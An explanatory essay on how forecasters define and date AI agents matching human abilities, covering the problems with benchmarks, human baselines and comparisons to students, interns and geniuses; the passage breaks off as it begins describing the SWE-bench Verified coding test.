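# Forecasts that AI agents will match or exceed human capabilities: methods and evidence

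## What does it mean for an AI agent to match or exceed people?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). It is built on a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a text sensibly. An agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the code, runs it, inspects the error, changes a line and runs it again, sometimes for hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. AI companies, research groups and survey panels have published dates for when such systems will do what skilled people do, ranging from 2028 to the end of the century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the speed of progress, but a good deal comes from forecasters dating different events.

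An agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check the result, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

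A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an agent's success rate is the share of those tasks it completes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that models learn to do very well on each benchmark soon after it appears and people then write a harder one, so forecasters can't combine the old and new scores into one long trend. A high score also may not show that a model is useful outside the test. The same essay notes that by 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

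When a measure does span years, forecasters usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on this scale, and the line is steeper when the quantity takes less time to double. If the doubling time is D and the quantity has to grow by a factor F to reach some threshold, reaching it takes D × log₂F. A thousandfold rise therefore takes about ten doublings.

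The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, illustrates extrapolation with the revenue of leading AI companies. Their revenue was roughly $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually, doubling in just under six months. At that rate, it would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The group concedes that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would indicate artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds. Both doubts apply to any extrapolation, because the trend may not continue and the chosen threshold may not measure what the forecaster intends.

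### The six parts of a claim

Public claims that AI agents will reach "human level" rarely specify everything needed to check them: the tasks, the people agents are compared with, the success rate, the budget of time and money, the amount of supervision, and the date by which it will happen.

Suppose a company announces an agent "as good as a programmer". The tasks might be small repairs with a test that confirms each one, or a year of looking after a program on which thousands of customers depend. The people might be students, typical professionals or the best engineers in the building, and even a fine engineer works slowly on code that she has never seen before. As for the success rate, an agent that completes half its tasks may be a bargain where a person can spot the failures at a glance, and a liability where nobody notices them for a month. (A common yardstick, the time horizon, is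 the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a 50% success rate unless its users give another.)

Budget and supervision get less attention than they should. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own researchers use agents, reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. In the preceding six months, over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so a count of unaided successes would exclude them.

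Forecast dates can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps between these events can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A date also needs a probability, because a year that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late differs from a target that a company hopes to hit.

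### Four claims under the same questions

OpenAI announced its best-known target in a livestream in autumn 2025. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI now describes the later goal as an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions, which is a considerably bigger claim because choosing what to study is much of a senior researcher's job. OpenAI has not specified a success rate, a budget or a human comparison group for the automated researcher. It declared the intern goal met in September 2026 "according to our measurements", and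 unless it publishes a test beforehand, it will also be the one to judge whether it has met the 2028 goal.

The AI Futures Project is far more specific about its automated coder, the milestone at which AI can take over the coding work of an AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The underlying model uses a more exact test. If the system were dropped into the present day and worked alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it would have to be as productive as the human coders would be with no AI at all. This bar is lower than it sounds, because human engineers with AI might still outperform AI by itself, and a company past the milestone could have good reason to keep them. The milestone also doesn't cover choosing experiments and interpreting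 their results, a skill the group calls research taste and reserves for a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), uses a third definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against 2025 performance, and at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. A footnote to the article words the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial system beats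 *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version compares systems with better human performers, but it drops the cost limit and no longer requires success in every occupation.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work, which the other three definitions leave out. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models mostly drafted and people then checked, define HLMI in two ways. In one place it means outperforming humans at every task. In another it means carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much weaker definition taken from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom. A reader who sees a forecast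 date for HLMI therefore has to check which of the two definitions the respondents were given.

| | OpenAI: automated AI researcher | AI Futures Project: automated coder | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | AI Impacts: high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Research on deep learning and alignment | All the coding work of an AI company | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task |
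| People | Not stated | The company's coders, working without AI | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | "Human workers" |
| Success rate | Not stated | No rate; total productivity must match | No rate; must outperform | No rate; must be better |
| Budget | Not stated | 5% of the company's computing power | At most five times the cost of human labour | Cheaper than human workers |
| Supervision | Under human supervision | No human coders; researchers may still direct | Not stated | Unaided |
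| By when | March 2028, a company target | Mid-2028, one forecaster's median | 2050, the experts' median if it happens before 2100 | 2042, the year respondents give it a 50% chance |

The dates in the bottom row, of which OpenAI's is the earliest, refer to different events. OpenAI's date is a goal for a system inside OpenAI. The mid-2028 date is the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, for a single kind of work at a single kind of company. In its next update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such forecasts leave out interruptions like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

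The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its own panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the 2050 date, unlike the others, depends on how long the panel takes to be convinced as well as on the technology. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100, and 2050 is the even-odds year only if it does. Without that condition, simple interpolation between the published percentiles puts the even-odds year in the later 2050s. The same panel's experts gave a median date of 2030, two decades earlier, for a much narrower milestone, an AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success.

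The hardest of the four definitions, used by AI Impacts, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines would meet most of the institute's criteria, yet the AI Impacts median is eight years earlier than the institute's. Different respondents and survey dates explain some of this, as does the gap between what is feasible and what a panel will acknowledge. Respondents also probably answer the general idea of a question and overlook its exact wording. Results from the latest AI Impacts survey suggest this. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave 2042 for every task but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the second should follow the first almost immediately. The researchers say they do not know why the gap is so large.

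### Two attempts at a general scale

Much of this confusion would go away if every forecaster used the same scale. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Levels of AGI* grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess without counting as a general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that the framework also describes progress in autonomy. It therefore directly addresses two of the six parts, people and supervision. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI would be at about the expert level.

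The main objection to the framework is that it grades systems by percentile without specifying the tasks or the sample of people to compare them with. It requires a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks, so the choice of tasks largely determines the grade. Because AI systems are superb at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder, two reasonable lists of tasks can put the same system on different levels.

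*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of human mental abilities. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Sarma and colleagues cite totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, two OpenAI models released in 2023 and 2025, with critical deficits in foundational abilities such as long-term memory.

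Extrapolating a single score of this kind gives a nearly worthless forecast, because the missing points are in particular abilities that may not improve at the same rate as those behind the earlier gains. For example, GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. Extrapolating that pace would put a score of 100% around the start of 2029.

The deeper objection is that the tests may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are said to measure. Psychologists designed these batteries for people, whose abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well on a short reasoning puzzle probably reasons well elsewhere. Researchers cannot assume the same of a machine trained on a large share of everything people have written, including such puzzles. Adding up the domain scores adds to the problem, since a system that could store no new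 memories might still score 90% yet be unable to hold a job that requires it to remember last week. The definition still improves on "human level" because other researchers can rerun the tests and dispute them. But it measures a profile of abilities, with no budget or supervision rule, and does not show whether an agent would finish a piece of work.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Once someone has chosen a milestone, there are roughly four ways to forecast the year AI will reach it. The least rigorous is informal comparison, in which an executive calls a system "PhD-level" or likens it to an intern, then names the year AI will reach the next level. Listeners have to fill in the six parts themselves, and they usually do so generously.

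To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a line to past values of the time horizon, computing power, revenue or a combined test score, then extends it to see when it crosses a threshold. METR, the nonprofit that devised the time-horizon measure, published a simple version in which the horizon grows exponentially with calendar time. The AI Futures Project objects that this version ignores both possible slowdowns in the growth of computing power and staff and the chance that AI will speed up AI research.

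Models with feedback use equations in which AI speeds up research, which improves the AI, while scarce computing power slows the loop. Forecasters run many simulations with different settings to produce a range of dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. When it rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Its forecasters changed their views more because of improvements to the modelling than because of new evidence about AI.

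Expert judgment covers surveys, standing panels and forecasting platforms where people bet or compete for accuracy. Experts can consider factors that equations leave out, but readers can't see how they weighed them. Sarma and colleagues point out that platforms need questions that somebody can settle, so they narrow the target, which probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys. Judgment also enters the other methods. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's modellers, moved his own model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

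## What goes wrong when an AI is compared with a student, an intern or a genius?

Most informal comparisons are brief remarks in interviews, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, based a full forecast on one in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He rated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) as roughly equal to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

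Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similar comparisons at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, while GPT-5 felt like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had already described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks and thinks ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but said it might take much longer. OpenAI's "automated research intern", which the company declared it had built in September 2026, is the most modest of these labels and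 the only one with a deadline that has passed.

Aschenbrenner's version is the one to take apart, because he wrote out steps that the others leave to the listener. It has three premises:

1. Each past model sits on a rung of human development.
2. Equal multiplications of effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) lift a model by equal distances.
3. The next rung up is a worker, someone a company could hire to do AI research.

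The forecast also depends on compute growing on schedule. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that it would increase 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, in the same range as his estimate for the four years before GPT-4.

### Placing a model on a rung

Aschenbrenner assigned each model a school level based on what had impressed people when it came out. His evidence for GPT-2 includes a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, which he calls very cherry-picked, and a passage about the American Civil War that was the best of ten attempts. He also mentions that GPT-2 could barely count to five. Schools grade a pupil's ordinary work, which they can do partly because it is not very far from her best. But a model's best work can be far better than its usual work, so a level based on its best is a poor guide to what it will do on the next request.

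Other people chose different human equivalents for the same models. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave her own comparisons in an interview with Dartmouth's engineering school, which The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Murati, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Preschooler | Not placed | Not placed |
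| GPT-3 | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-school student | College student |
| What comes next | AI researcher or engineer, by the end of 2027 | PhD level on specific tasks, in about a year and a half | GPT-5, a PhD-level expert in any topic |

Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman had all worked at OpenAI, yet they compared GPT-3 to people of three different ages. If a toddler is two, an elementary-school pupil eight, a high-school student sixteen and a college student twenty, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals fourteen years of growing up in Murati's comparison, eight in Aschenbrenner's and four in Altman's. No measurement could settle which of them is right, because no test of a model gives an age.

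Murati's prediction also shows how easily a forecast based on a label can seem to come true. Her year and a half ran to about the end of 2025, and Altman announced a PhD-level model in August 2025. But Murati had limited her claim to specific tasks, while Altman extended his to any topic. Dartmouth's account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), also includes her qualification. OpenAI made the prediction and also described its own model as PhD-level.

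Even a formal exam doesn't settle which kind of person a model matches, because its result can place the model at several levels at once. GPT-4 scored about 53% in early 2023 on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. When the benchmark's creators tested people on the problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. GPT-4, the model likened to a smart high-schooler, therefore scored higher than a doctoral student.

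Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that comparing GPT-4 to a high-schooler overstates its ability. A typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, he wrote, but she can learn to drive, and she almost certainly won't invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue for thickening pizza sauce. If GPT-4 were as able as a high-schooler, it would already be doing far more of the jobs that high-schoolers do. Slow adoption by employers could explain some of that gap, but it can't explain errors such as the glue recommendation.

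Kannegieter then went further and concluded that language models cannot reason. He based this partly on their scores on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. By July 2024 the best system had scored 43%, against a human average of 84%. But in December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. Kannegieter had made the ladder's mistake in reverse. A person who fails simple puzzles probably struggles with reasoning elsewhere, but the models' failure in mid-2024 was a poor guide to what later models could learn to do.

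### Do equal increases in compute buy equal rungs?

Aschenbrenner's estimates give only two steps for checking this premise. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, training compute rose about a hundredfold, with little change in the algorithms, and the models went from preschool to elementary school level. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose by a further factor of roughly 30 to 100, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 10 to 100. Effective compute therefore grew between 300-fold and 10,000-fold, while the models went from elementary school level to the upper end of high school. The second step was larger in both effective compute and school years, which is consistent with the premise. But almost any relationship would fit two steps when the size of one is uncertain by a factor of about thirty and the school levels were assigned by impression.

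There is good evidence that models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add compute, and *Situational Awareness* points out that scores on some benchmarks also follow smooth trends when plotted on suitable scales. This is weaker than a claim about years of schooling, because converting test scores into school years is a separate step. Aschenbrenner does the conversion by eye, and he himself describes the extrapolation as rough and qualitative.

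Levels of schooling also rank people without measuring how far apart they are. A high-school student ranks above an elementary-school pupil, but nobody can say whether the gap between them equals the gap between high school and a doctorate. The levels also differ in content, since early schooling covers many subjects and a doctorate covers a tiny part of one. No school level comes after a doctorate, so anyone who extends the scale has to choose what comes next. Amodei chose a Nobel laureate and Aschenbrenner chose an employee. Both seem like natural next steps, but they are very different forecasts.

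The comparison with a human worker also depends on what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", meaning fixes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it tools. He concedes that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute. But they are needed to turn a chatbot into a colleague, and he writes that if they fall short, the result may be expert chatbots that never become expert coworkers. So even if equal increases in compute did produce equal steps in ability, they would lead to a chatbot that answers questions much better. Turning it into a worker depends on unhobbling, a separate trend to which he attaches no firm number.

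### Why exams tell us less about machines than about people

Human abilities correlate with one another. The English psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. Exams rely on this correlation. An admissions test takes a few hours and samples a small part of what a university will demand, but its designers can validate it by checking whether higher scorers tend to get better grades later. The score is predictive because, in people, it correlates with many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as remembering last week's lecture or noticing that a result looks odd.

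Nobody has shown that the same links hold in a language model. Aschenbrenner defends GPT-4's exam results by saying that the companies work hard to keep test questions out of the training data. Even if they succeed completely, so that the score accurately measures how the model does on unseen exam questions, it is still weak evidence that the model can do the rest of a job.

AI models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies on this when it combines many tests into one index. Models may have some general ability, but that doesn't justify ranking them as students, interns or geniuses. People reading a CV rely on a correlation between exam results and work that exams don't test, and correlations among benchmarks don't establish the same link for AI. Benchmarks are closer to exams than to that work. Naam notes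 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that their makers need tasks that software can score mechanically, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in ordinary work.

Researchers call the result an uneven ability profile, or jaggedness, meaning that a model performs at a superhuman level on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes an example from Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time". Any teenager with an Olympiad medal can read a clock, and being unable to would suggest a medical problem, but a model can have this gap without malfunctioning.

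The observation is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and assume they are simple, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If he was right, people's sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for a machine, and so is a scale based on stages of human development, because it relies entirely on that sense.

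The paradox is of limited use because it does not identify which skills machines will take longest to match. Machines have also since become good at recognising faces and speech, which once looked like prime examples of it. Nor is every gap between tasks a case of jaggedness. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve its models. The company calls this jagged, but a human intern would probably also find it easier to monitor a training run than to write serious infrastructure code, so some of the difference may be ordinary difficulty. The clock example is better evidence of jaggedness because the AI's order of difficulty there is the reverse of a human's.

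### What a job title adds

Comparing an AI with an employee instead of a student brings in several abilities that exams don't test even in people, because employers expect to find out about them during the first months of work. Aschenbrenner recognized this when he compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. He noted that such a person becomes quite useful within a month, and hoped that models able to take in very long texts could learn the job in the same way.

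He also hoped to extend how long a model could usefully think. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes' work and millions to several months'. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats a month in a job as a month of thinking. During that month, an employee also learns which colleague's results to double-check and which part of the code everyone is afraid to touch. Much of this is never written down. Kannegieter quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who kept finding questions in their own work that had no good answer online or in books, even though some expert had a solid answer and had never recorded it. Giving a model more to read would not supply those answers.

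Judgment is even harder to test. A person with a PhD has usually spent years on original research, abandoned the parts that were going nowhere and defended the rest before examiners. As a description of an AI, "PhD-level" covers the knowledge but not this experience. In its account of GPT-5's early uses in science, OpenAI warns that the model can produce plausible but false citations and proofs, and can follow unproductive lines of reasoning unless somebody corrects it. The company adds that "Expert oversight remains essential". A doctoral student who needed that much correction would not be close to graduating, however much she knew.

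Amodei's definition of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is more careful than the slogan, since it specifies long unsupervised tasks as well as brilliance. But the word "country" implies that the AIs would differ from one another as people do. Copies of one model share the same training and tend to share its blind spots, so asking more of them to check a result helps less than asking more people. People have had different teachers and hold different prejudices, so one of them may well catch what the others miss.

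### What the comparisons get right

Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI progress to growing from a preschooler to a high-schooler in four years got people to notice how fast AI was changing. A listener with no technical background learns something from it, but nothing from "effective compute rose by between four and a half and six orders of magnitude". Aschenbrenner called the comparison difficult and flawed when he made it, and he warned that progress could stall if developers ran short of training data.

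Much of Aschenbrenner's forecast has also held up, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it in 2024 because GPT-4 was unlike a high-schooler. In June 2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which PhD holders in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to match the specialists within a generation or two. That September, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten the PhD holders it had recruited to answer the hardest subset, but cautioned that this did not make o1 better than a PhD holder in every respect. Aschenbrenner had also written that models were held back because they couldn't use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first and managed only short exchanges. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors. Developers did use reinforcement learning in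 this way, and agents that run for hours at a command line are now routine.

The ladder contributed very little to that success. He succeeded by extending trends in compute and making a shrewd list of engineering problems that looked solvable, and neither depends on the comparison with schoolchildren. He needed the ladder only for the final inference, from "models will improve about as much again" to "models will do an AI researcher's job". That inference has yet to be tested, since his deadline is the end of 2027.

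The best way to answer these objections is to define a test for the label. OpenAI partly did this for "expert" in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), which reports that the model, when allowed to reason at length, was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases on tasks from more than 40 occupations. This is much more informative than "a PhD-level expert in any topic", and much less flattering, because the experts did better in the other half. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a later comparison, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. These researchers work for the company that makes the model, and a tool that is available at any hour can be more useful than a colleague without being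 as capable. Even so, this comparison is clearer than calling a model an "intern", because the alternative is specified.

### OpenAI's research intern

By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that people direct and that can handle "well-defined research tasks", including some that would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. This definition specifies the kind of work, the supervision and a rough length. Other companies could adopt it, and critics could at least ask to see the tasks.

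The definition gives no success rate, and because it says "including", a system that usually failed on tasks of several days but sometimes finished one would arguably qualify. The longest tasks for which the summary of OpenAI's November update gives a success rate would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days. The definition also doesn't limit cost or the time people spend checking, though a supervisor who has to redo the analysis hasn't saved a few days. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

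"Well-defined" also leaves out a large part of research. Someone has to turn a vague worry about a model into a question that an experiment could answer, and at OpenAI people still do this. They also set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes the system as a parallel layer of labour around the researchers, who hand out bounded pieces of work to many agents at once. Such a system is useful but doesn't much resemble an intern, and in some ways it is better because it can work on a dozen problems at once, which no intern can do.

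Calling an AI system an intern is most misleading about how it will improve. Laboratories take on interns partly because interns become researchers, after months of watching experiments fail and learning from their supervisors which ones were worth running. The label therefore makes "researcher by March 2028" sound like the normal course of a career. But for AI to make that progress, OpenAI has to train better models, and these will acquire research judgment only if its training methods can teach it.

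There are early signs that AI agents might contribute research ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the OpenAI staff responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all of their ideas for both models to people. These are a few employees' recollections about their employer's product, so they can't establish much. But they concern the ability to come up with ideas, which separates a researcher from an intern, and one interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep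 their lead in it for long.

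## Why can a test score overstate what an agent can do?

A benchmark is much better than a label like "intern" because other people can rerun it. A good result usually leads to a headline that AI now "beats humans" at something. That claim holds only if the people in the comparison are the ones the reader has in mind, and if an AI that scores high also has the ability the benchmark is named after. Either condition can fail even when the score is accurate.

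### Which people set the human score

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Researchers recruit people, perhaps from a profession or through a website that pays for short online jobs, give them the problems under a time limit, and combine their results into one number. Every step affects that number. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual puzzles and games, compares AI systems with a different human baseline on each of three benchmarks: a novice player, the median of 106 online participants, and the average of 16 adults with university degrees.

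ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to the abstract puzzles that Kannegieter cited (now called ARC-AGI-1), has one of the better-documented human baselines. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested 407 people in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes and $5 for each puzzle they solved. They solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted. The foundation then discarded puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. On the remaining puzzles, the success rate was 66%, or 75% when averaged puzzle by puzzle. The paper also reports that people solved 100% of these puzzles, because at least two people had solved each one. A model that scored 70% would exceed the 62% and 66% figures but not the other two.

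The 100% figure follows from the selection rule, and it describes the combined results of a group. Suppose everyone had an even chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of everyone else. Each person would average 50%, yet if ten people tried each puzzle, at least two would solve it 98.9% of the time. *H-ARC* (2024) reports a similar group figure for ARC-AGI-1, where 98.8% of tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten online participants who tried them. The paper uses this figure as evidence that people can solve the puzzles. It is good evidence of that, but weak evidence of what one person would score.

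Whether o3 outperformed people on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which people it is compared with. Its score of 87.5% was slightly above the human average of 84% but well below the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who first checked the benchmark's private puzzles, though these comparisons involve different subsets of the puzzles.

A human baseline can also be higher than the average person's performance. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small video games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation tested 486 members of the public, ten to a game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. A player's score depends on how many actions they take on each level compared with the median for people who completed it, so people who gave up don't count towards the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates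 from the foundation's game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had a motive to publish a low figure because its model had just done badly, but other researchers can check the figure against the same logs.

Readers can adjust for such choices only if somebody describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why they have none. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that only about a third compared the models with people.

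Chollet and colleagues report that people took 2.7 minutes on average to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper on the same series, reports about five minutes. A discrepancy of that size would complicate METR's time horizon, which is measured in human experts' working time.

### Human parity in translation, 2018

The best-studied case of a human comparison going wrong predates today's agents. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had compared translations with the Chinese originals, one sentence at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately each conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine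 and human translations, and they found no such difference. They warned that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

If parity is defined as the lack of a statistically significant difference between human and machine scores, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. When the raters are careless or rate too few sentences, the test may miss a real difference.

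In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave professional translators the same human and machine translations and asked them to choose the better of each pair. When the professionals judged isolated sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, with the rest ties, and the difference was not significant. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. One article concerned a new app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, one of them beginning with "Twitter", but a reader who saw only one of those sentences would have had little reason to object.

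The test had two other weaknesses. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original prose and so easier for a machine to translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the evidence no longer supported parity when only text originally written in Chinese was used. The raters' expertise also mattered. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reported that two professional translators rated the human version significantly above the machine's, while three language-technology researchers saw a smaller difference that was not significant. Five raters is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the others.

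The 2018 claim was premature, and a forecaster who recorded 2018 as the year machines matched human translators would have been years too early. Machines did keep closing the gap with human translators. By 2025 the organisers of a task at WMT (2025), the field's annual evaluation conference, wrote that machine translation was close to human quality for general text in widely used languages, but far from it for specialised text such as law and finance. The conference had by then changed its methods. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes an evaluation with professional annotators and whole documents as source texts.

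### Leaked answers and faulty graders

From 2024 until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding agents. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent never sees.

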